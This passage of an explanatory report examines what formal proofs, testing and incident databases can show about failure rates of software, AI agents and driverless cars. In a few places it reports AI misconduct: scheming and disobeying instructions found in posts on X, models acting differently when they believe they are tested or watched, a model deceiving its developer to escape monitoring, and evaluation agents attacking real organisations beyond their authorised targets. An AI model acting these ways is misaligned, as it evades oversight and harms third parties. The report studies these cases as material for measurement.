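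*who watches the watchers* describes how another Claude agent fuzzed the library over a weekend, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One, in a part of the library that nobody had verified, allowed an attacker to make the program unavailable. The other was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the conclusion that both bugs were outside what the proofs cover.

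The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) records a fix on 14 April for what is apparently the same runtime fault, although the release notes name a different function from the original report.

Even without these bugs, the theorem would cover only files that the library itself has compressed. An attacker would send a file made some other way, and the library could do almost anything with that file, including crash, without contradicting the theorem.

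### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS uses formal methods more widely than most companies. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe engineers who write mathematical models of their designs in the languages TLA+ and P. A program then searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a rule. The engineers used P when they changed how AWS's main storage service keeps its data consistent, and they found several design errors with it early in development. Teams working on DynamoDB, a large database service, also use P.

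On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program regularly writes a new plan for these entries. Three others, called Enactors, each try to apply the latest plan, so the work continues if one fails. The outage began with a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a certain order.

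1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and then got stuck waiting for the others.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor resumed. It did not repeat its check, so it replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor started deleting very old plans, including the one that had just come into use.

The directory then had no addresses for DynamoDB in that region. The Enactors also could not apply another plan because the earlier one was missing, so people had to repair the entries by hand.

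Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a talk later that year that nobody had verified this software (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, automatic transcript). The team had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but not of this one, so the outage was not caused by a failed proof.

It also isn't clear that a proof would have prevented the outage. The team later built a model in TLA+ and found that the original design was correct. The code had drifted from the design through small changes over the years. As *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out, a model made at the start would not have revealed the race condition, which did not exist yet. Someone would have had to update the model and compare it with the code after every change.

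Comparing the model with the code is getting easier. Howard's team gave both to Amazon Q, an AI assistant, and asked where they differed. Some differences were harmless simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code, ran the comparison again, and had the repaired software working in every region by 28 October. An outsider without AWS's resources also published a model of the race within weeks, though by then they knew what to look for (*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, 2025).

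Most of the disruption came after the directory was working again. DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but some other AWS services had trouble until the following afternoon. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with many of the physical servers it manages. It tried to restore so many connections at once that they timed out before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Brooker and Desai call this a metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the original cause has gone. They write that the usual formal properties (something bad never happens, or something good eventually does) describe such failures poorly. AWS increasingly studies them by simulation.

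### How many incidents a proof can remove

None of these works gives a failure rate for the same system with and without a proof. A rough estimate is still possible if a company knows how many of its incidents are of the kind that the proof excludes. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company has 100 incidents a year and 20 of them belong to that kind. The proof's assumptions hold in 95% of the places where the company runs the software. The proof then prevents 19 incidents, and 81 remain:

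remaining incidents = N × (1 − s × a) = 100 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.95) = 81

Here N is the number of incidents before the proof, s is the share of those incidents that are of the kind the proof excludes, and a is the share of that kind that would have occurred where the proof's assumptions hold. The example sets a equal to the share of deployments where the assumptions hold, which is right only if incidents are spread evenly across deployments. If the 5% of deployments where the assumptions fail are the busiest and account for half the incidents, the proof prevents only 10 incidents.

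| Share of incidents that the proof excludes | Share of these that occur where its assumptions hold | Incidents left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80 |
| 20% | 95% | 81 |
| 20% | 50% | 90 |
| 2% | 95% | 98 |
| 70% | 95% | 33 |

The last two rows use proportions from Fonseca and colleagues' 555 bug reports. Only 2% concerned the protocol, the part researchers had verified in the three research systems. About 70% concerned either how each server stores its data or the tools for managing the system. Bug reports are not incidents, and one protocol bug may do more damage than many bugs in the management tools. But the comparison suggests that the choice of what to verify can matter much more than whether the assumptions hold 95% or 100% of the time.

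For the bank's payment agent, s is probably small, because a proof that the agent never dismisses a reported match doesn't cover names the tool misses, as happened with the €40,000 payment.

The estimate also assumes that nothing else changes. Brooker and Desai report that engineers who can check a design formally become bolder about speeding it up. In one database, formal models helped engineers cut the messages needed to commit a change from two round trips to one and a half. Brooker and Desai see this as a benefit, and it is one if the models cover everything the faster design could break. If a bank raised its agent's payment limits because someone had verified the agent, the bank might lose some of the safety it had gained.

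### What a clean test record shows

Testing can produce a failure rate directly, or at least an upper limit on one. Suppose a program fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the chance of a clean record is only 5%:

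(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the bank tests 10,000 alerts and finds no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the bank would find no violations in 10,000 tests less than 5% of the time. With 40,000 alerts a year, a rate at the bound would mean 12 violations a year, so the bank could find none in testing and still have one a month. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

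The runs have to be independent and similar to what the program will handle in use. Exact repeats are not independent. If the bank runs its agent deterministically and tests the same alert 10,000 times, it gets the same answer every time, and those runs count as only one test.

The 105 million clean runs of lean-zip's verified code are good evidence that memory faults are hard to find, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary users. If the runs were independent samples of ordinary use, they would give an upper bound of about one memory fault in 35 million runs. But they came from a fuzzer, which chooses strange inputs to cause failures and often makes them by altering earlier ones.

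The race condition at AWS posed a different problem. Howard said that a test could run that part of the code a million times without producing the unlucky sequence. By the rule of three, a million clean runs leave room for up to 3 failures per million. If the software applied a plan every minute in 30 regions, which is an invented figure, it would run about 16 million times a year and could fail up to 47 times. A bound that reassures one user may be useless for a service that repeats an operation millions of times. The delays that caused the race also might not have occurred in a test environment.

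### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need

3.00 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

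This is the best case, since any death increases the distance required. Measuring the death rate takes even more driving than putting a limit on it. If deaths occur independently, a company needs to record about 96 to estimate the rate to within 20%, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count (1.96 ÷ √96 = 0.2). At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles. Less serious crashes are much more common, so companies can estimate those rates much sooner, and the measured crash rates of driverless cars now come from driving in real traffic.

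Strictly, the miles count only if the car stays the same. A company that updates the driving software halfway through has 137 million miles of evidence about each version. It can argue that the second version resembles the first, but that argument relies on engineering judgement rather than the mileage.

### Rates too low to test

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Aviation authorities expect the probability of a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this rate, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand identical machines.

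Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish such rates. They also considered having two teams write separate programs for the same job, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs shared a substantial number of errors. If each program failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. To rule out common failures, however, engineers would have to test the two programs together for about as long as it would take to test a single program to the same standard.

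Errors are sometimes independent. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result on any of their random programs. They think this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. So engineers can't assume that shared failures are either frequent or rare, and Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't settle the question when the required failure rate is extremely low.

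Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it. On one standard way of representing ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is only about one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify some confidence in the next thousand, but very little in the next million. Anyone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion must have had strong reasons to believe it before the test began.

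A proof could be one of those reasons, but it is hard to put a number on. A correct proof that fits the real system would reduce the probability of the failure it excludes to zero, while a proof about the wrong system would leave that probability unchanged. A person who isn't sure which of these applies can express their uncertainty about the proof as a probability.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

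Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to combine the two kinds of evidence for systems with two channels, one of which is "possibly perfect". A nuclear reactor, for example, may have a complicated main system that shuts it down in an emergency and a much simpler backup. Engineers can test the main system well enough to estimate how often it fails when called on. The backup may be simple enough to prove correct, in which case it might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in its working life.

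The overall system fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion. If the backup is perfect, this never happens. If it has a flaw, the worst assumption is that it fails every time the main channel does. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(backup is not perfect)

Two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied this way, because conditions that make one channel fail may well make the other fail too. But the backup is either perfect or flawed, and that doesn't vary from one occasion to the next, so an engineer learns nothing about which it is from finding that today's emergency was difficult for the main channel.

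The bank could treat its language-model agent as the main channel and the few lines of code that change "dismiss" to "escalate" as the backup. An occasion is an alert for which the sanctions tool has reported a match.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| The agent handles 3,000 varied test alerts correctly, so its failure rate is at most about 3/3,000 | 0.001 |
| The engineers have proved the code correct, but they see a 5% chance of some flaw in the proof, its assumptions or the installation | 0.05 |
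| Bound on the probability that the bank dismisses a matched alert | 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 |

To show the same rate by testing alone, the bank would need about 60,000 test alerts without a failure. The proof has therefore saved 57,000 tests. (The table treats the first figure as if it were the agent's known failure rate. A full calculation would also include the chance that the true rate is higher.)

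The multiplication is valid only if the test alerts resemble the real ones, every dismissal passes through the code, and the code can overrule the agent. The doubts about the two channels must also be independent. If one employee misread the bank's policy and then wrote both the test alerts and the specification, that mistake would make both figures wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with shared doubts by giving them a probability of their own and assuming that both channels fail if the doubt is justified. If the bank thinks there is one chance in a thousand of such a misunderstanding, the bound becomes

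0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00105

The bank can now claim only about 1 in 950, which is no better than the figure for the agent alone. A small doubt that affects both channels can therefore cancel the whole benefit of the proof.

Changed operating conditions can invalidate both figures at once. Suppose the supplier updates the sanctions tool so that it sometimes returns "possible match" instead of "match". The agent's tests didn't include that phrase, so its failure rate is unknown. The code looks only for "match" and lets the new cases through, so it is certainly not perfect for them. The theorem about the code is still true, but the bank has no bound until it tests the agent again and proves a new property.

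The 5% is also a judgement rather than a measurement, but the record of verified software gives some guidance. Fonseca and colleagues found at least one bug in or around each of the three systems they examined, and CompCert's first stage had several. Claiming a 95% chance that a whole system of that size is perfect would ignore this record. For a few lines of code with one simple rule, 95% seems reasonable. A verified neural network would need extra caution because of rounding on the chip.

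### A bound on the harm an AI system does

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes obtaining a similar bound for much more capable AI, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The result could be, for example, that the chance of a certain kind of harm is below one in a million per year.

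A proof based on a world model would address the specification gap more directly than a proof of robustness does, because its specification covers effects in the world and not just a network's output. For the bank, the specification might be that fewer than one in 100,000 payments reaches a person under sanctions. But the world model would have to describe how often sanctioned people try to send money, how they disguise their names, and how they react once they discover which disguises work.

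Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can verify the world model. A proof is about symbols, and only observation can show whether those symbols match the world. For the threats that cause most concern, such as engineered diseases or the manipulation of people, nobody has a complete and accurate model. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the present state of such systems precisely enough to use one.

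The arithmetic for shared doubts shows how serious this is. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, and experts see a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. If they can't say anything about what happens in that case, the overall bound is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model. Reducing the chance of an error in the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would not noticeably change the bound, but halving the doubt about the model would halve it.

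One reply from supporters of the approach is that a world model doesn't need to be exact as long as it is cautious. A model that allows for every wind speed up to 100 kilometres an hour does not have to predict the wind. But wider ranges leave more true properties unproved, as they do when ranges are carried through a neural network. For a drone, engineers can probably find a range that is wide enough to include real conditions and narrow enough to be useful. It is much harder to see what range would cover everything a money launderer might try.

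A second reply is that operators can check the model while the system runs, and switch to something simpler and safer if reality departs from it. AWS already runs such checks on some of its software. Brooker and Desai describe its tool PObserve, which compares the logs of running services with the behaviour that a formal model allows. Such a check might have revealed that the DNS software had drifted from its design, if AWS had had a model of it. But a monitor has to react before the damage is done, and at AWS the addresses disappeared as soon as the second Enactor deleted the plan.

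Supporters also point out that the proposal doesn't require a model of the whole world. A company could start with a narrow task and give the AI no means of acting outside it. That makes the model smaller, but it adds the assumption that the AI can't act outside the task, which also needs evidence.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as director. Its original plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI to produce solutions together with proofs, and try the results in areas such as managing an electricity grid. A grid suits the method well because engineers have equations for how it behaves and years of measurements to compare them with, whereas the bank has no such equations for its customers.

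## What incident rates can be calculated for AI systems?

People can count an AI system's failures in real use even when nobody can model how the system affects the world. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the system was used, which companies rarely publish. Driverless cars are the main exception, because a regulator collects crash reports and one large operator publishes its miles.

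### Twice the incidents, half the rate

Suppose the bank's agent handled 10,000 alerts in its first year and wrongly dismissed 10 of them. In its second year it handled 40,000 and wrongly dismissed 20. The number of incidents doubled, but the rate per alert fell by half. The bank doesn't find all of these mistakes, though. In the first year its staff rechecked few dismissals and found 20% of the wrong ones. In the second year they rechecked more and found 50%.

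| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts handled | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong dismissals | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong dismissals per 1,000 alerts | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share that staff found | 20% | 50% |
| Known wrong dismissals | 2 | 10 |

Someone who saw only the last row would think that the agent had become five times worse, when it had become twice as good.

known incidents = exposure × true rate × share that people find and report

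An outsider usually knows only the left side of this equation, so a rise could come from any of the three factors on the right. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same three factors as the reason incident databases can't measure risk. A database that counts several reports of one event separately adds another error.

### Databases built from news reports

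The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors review each submission, which makes the records fairly reliable but slow to appear. The records depend heavily on journalism, so the database over-represents prominent cases and those covered by English-language media.

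Incidents recorded in the database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If people also used AI systems 55% more in 2025, and the same share of incidents reached the database, the rate per use did not change. Nobody has a worldwide figure for use that could show whether this happened.

The OECD's monitor automatically collects AI incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database had for the whole of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both sources show a sharp increase. But the sources aren't independent, because both rely on the news, and both counts would rise if journalists simply wrote more about AI.

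According to Stanford HAI, 8% of organisations surveyed reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that reported any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey has a proper denominator, the number of organisations asked, but it doesn't adjust for how much each one used AI, and it depends on managers noticing and admitting incidents.

Abraham and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database against collision reports from California, which requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year. If the database followed real events closely, its monthly count of driverless-car incidents should have risen and fallen with the official reports. The correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Allowing for late reporting raised it to 0.199 at most,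 which could still be chance. The database had no such incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month.

This comparison shows that the database's monthly totals are a poor guide to how often driverless cars collide. It is somewhat unfair, because the database also covers other places and is meant to record notable harms rather than minor collisions. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, founded the database, so this is not a hostile assessment.

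The researchers also divided incident counts by miles driven. From late 2020 to late 2024, the count was almost flat, while the rate per million miles fell. They conclude that growth in driving, rather than rising risk, explains the number of incidents. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with an unchanged rate.

For most kinds of AI, incidents can't be divided by miles driven. In the same work, Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices of people. They used the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for use. Stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool rather than the number of fakes made with it, and one fraudster may make thousands.

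### Cases that people posted on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for incidents that newspapers miss, using posts on the social network X, where users share screenshots of what their AI systems have done. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't want, but also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

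| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts with suitable search terms and a screenshot or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

The figure of 698 incidents depends on the minimum score the researchers required. Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score for evidence that is clear but may be partial, concern something minor or come from a source of doubtful credibility. If the researchers had required a score of 7, they would have reported 30 incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the scores. In a test, its scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other, but the test used only 52 posts, which the researchers had picked.

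The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, so more discussion of the topic doesn't fully explain the rise. Greater use of AI agents might explain it. If people gave agents 4.9 times as many tasks in February and March 2026 as in October and November 2025, the rate of incidents per task did not change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the increase could reflect more use of agents, more attention to good evidence, or a change in how the models behave.

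The collection can show that behaviour previously reported mainly from experiments also happens in ordinary use. Readers can't use it to work out how often this happens or which company's model does it most, because a model with more users on X will produce more screenshots.

Other collections count such cases differently. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. The OECD monitor records news coverage of the 698 cases as a single incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

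| Source | Figure | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 362 in 2025 | Minor events, and events outside English-language news |
| OECD monitor | 435 in January 2026 | Anything that did not reach the news |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 in five months | Anything that nobody posted on X with a screenshot or chat link |
| METR | 44 so far | Cases where the user's intention was unclear |

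The bank's €40,000 payment probably wouldn't appear in any of them. The bank may not know about it, and if it did, it would have little reason to tell a journalist or post a screenshot.

### Crashes per million miles

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated cars under a Standing General Order. The threshold is far lower than for a police report, so the files include many light contacts. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 distinct incidents by removing updated versions of the same report, crashes in car parks and cases where the automation was not confirmed to be on, and by merging reports about the same crash.

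The data collected under the order include crashes but not miles driven, which only a few companies publish. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is one of them. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
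|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes, excluding those on freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

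The number of serious crashes is small despite the large mileage. The rates imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. A standard Poisson calculation, which treats crashes as independent random events, puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the rates imply about 182, compared with 1,023 expected for human drivers, and the range narrows to roughly 79% to 85%.

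These ranges account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark, such as in the adjustment for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be lower, but by a smaller margin (74%).

Crash rates also depend on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count each of its cars separately, so the human figures must count crashed vehicles too. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower number would make their crash rate relative to human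 drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

Waymo's staff have also published earlier results in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Those involving an injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

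### Independent checks and criticism

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, is the most useful outside check. Researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and kept the 22% that they judged people would normally have reported to the police. But according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), they discarded about 25% of the reports. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

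Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Because that rate is based on 64 crashes, the difference could be between about 60% and 76% when allowing for chance alone.

According to Collision Repair Mag, another trade publication, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one extra crash could change the result by nearly half.

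For San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes on its own page. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate for busy districts and unreported crashes. Both figures favour Waymo, but they give very different impressions of how large the benefit is.

Which crashes to count is partly a matter of judgement. According to Jang, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that IIHS had judged not reportable. If all of those, about 92 crashes, should have counted and were spread evenly among the companies, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.0 per million miles, still half the human rate.

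Jang also avoided the shortage of mileage figures by comparing the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have. This comparison can include every company, but it can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was also smaller, at 0.23 to 0.46 times.

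Jang also found that driverless cars' crashes injured people less often partly because about half of the cars had no passengers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and in 66% of the human drivers'. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars, rather than better driving, accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars may also explain part of Waymo's lower injury rate, but its airbag rate depends much less on passengers and shows the same 82% reduction.

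The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which can distort any study that relies on them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and checked its answers against separate data on where the vehicles had touched. Those data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. Structured fields can also mislead. In 791 crashes, only the automated car needed a tow, partly because operators tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, whatever the damage.

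Others object that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people and old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that addresses the objection about old cars. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo says it can't produce a similar rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

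Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the result but argues that being safer than humans is still too low a standard. Crash rates can't settle that dispute because it is about what society should tolerate.

Even these data leave gaps. Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries. To show that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about as many miles as Waymo has driven in total, without a single death. The cities where Waymo operates have little snow. The cars' software has also changed, so the average may not describe the current version. The results also cover only Waymo, and a competitor that doesn't publish its mileage could be much better or much worse.

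### A proof about safe distances

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, has tried to guarantee safety by mathematical proof as well as by driving. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The model expresses rules such as "keep a safe distance" and "right of way is given, not taken" in mathematical terms. The paper proves that a car that follows these rules will never cause a crash, under stated assumptions about how it and other road users can move.

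The simplest rule concerns a car behind another in the same lane. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car brakes as hard as possible:

safe distance = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car brakes at rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a during its response time ρ and then brakes at rate b. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term gives the distance the front car covers before it stops.

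Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), the response time is half a second, a is 3, b is 5 and B is 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.4 + 46.2 − 25, or about 31.6 metres. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 43 metres. If it still keeps 31.6 metres, it can hit the car in front even though the theorem is correct and the software follows the rule. It can also hit the car in front if its sensors misjudge the distance.

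RSS also defines what it means to cause a crash. Under its definition, a car that keeps its distance and gets hit from behind did not cause the crash, but Waymo and IIHS would both count the crash if it was serious enough. Such crashes are common for driverless cars. In rear-end crashes above Jang's severity threshold, automated cars struck another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the ratio was 1. For a fleet like that, the distance rule can exclude only a small share of rear-end crashes.

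The 2017 paper gives a proof but no crash rates. The crash figures from Waymo and IIHS can't show whether following the RSS rules reduces crashes, because they don't include how often a car broke a rule. To test this, researchers would need a fleet operator to publish both violations and crashes per mile. They could then check whether software versions with fewer violations also crashed less. They would also have to count crashes the cars didn't cause, since a car that brakes hard to restore a safe distance might be hit from behind more often.

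### Do recorders prevent crashes?

None of the incident counts and crash rates above separates systems with good logs or proofs from systems without them. Waymo's figures can't provide that comparison because sensors monitor its whole fleet, so there is no unmonitored group. The figures show that the whole system, including its sensors, software, maps, remote staff and careful choice of cities, crashes less than people do, but not how much any one part contributes.

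The nearest comparison of accident rates with and without records is for human drivers. Wouters and Bos (2000), of the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, compared company vehicles that had data recorders with similar vehicles that did not. They estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20% on average (*Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*).

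Any such effect has to come from people, because a recorder doesn't control the vehicle. Drivers who know that their employer can see how fast they took a corner may slow down, because they could lose their bonus or their job. This probably doesn't carry over to a language model. The bank's agent doesn't face these consequences, and if the bank turns logging on without changing the text the model receives, the model performs the same calculation as before.

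Telling the model about the log could change its behaviour, but not necessarily for the better. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several cases in which a model mistook a real conversation for a test and adjusted its answers. A model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check would look safer in the log than it is elsewhere.

A recorder can also help after the event. A manager can use it to discuss a near miss with a driver, and the bank's engineers can similarly use a log to find out why the agent missed a spelling and correct the search. This can reduce incidents even if the model doesn't behave differently when watched, but only if somebody reads the records and fixes the problems they find. Recording may also change how the people around the agent behave. A manager who has to sign a recorded approval before the agent can dismiss alerts without review may think harder about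 the decision. Wouters and Bos's result makes that plausible, but their 20% figure can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

A bank could measure the effect of a new log by introducing it in half of its branches, chosen at random, and having independent staff recheck the same number of dismissals in every branch. Without equal rechecking, the branches with better records would find more of their own mistakes and appear less safe.

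### What incident-reporting laws will supply

Two laws should produce more reliable numerators for incident rates. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days. Because the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, Article 73 will probably produce few reports before December 2027.

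California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information.

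Reports under these laws will be an improvement because they won't depend on whether a journalist or a user on X found the case interesting. Companies will still have to notice incidents and decide that they qualify. The €40,000 payment would almost certainly fall outside SB 53 and probably outside Article 73.

Neither law requires a company to report how much people used the system. If European authorities received 50 reports one year and 100 the next, they could investigate each case and look for common causes, but they could not tell whether AI had become more dangerous. NHTSA's crash files present the same problem to a reader who doesn't know how many miles the vehicles drove.

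California requires companies testing driverless cars to report their yearly miles along with their collisions, which shows that a regulator can ask for both numbers. For other AI systems, the right unit depends on the work. It might be alerts for a bank's agent, consultations for a medical chatbot, or actions that change a file or move money for a general agent. Companies that keep automatic logs could often produce these totals easily. The bank could report the 40,000 alerts it knows its agent handles each year without revealing anything about a customer.

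## What did records contribute when AI agents caused incidents in 2026?

Some of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened during cyber evaluations, which test how well AI agents can break into computer systems. Agents that were authorised to attack only practice targets acted against real organisations. The testers keep a transcript of each run, with the agent's instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

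The transcripts let investigators reconstruct most of what the agents had done, sometimes months later. They did not prevent the incidents, which outsiders have rarely been able to rerun.

### A search through old transcripts

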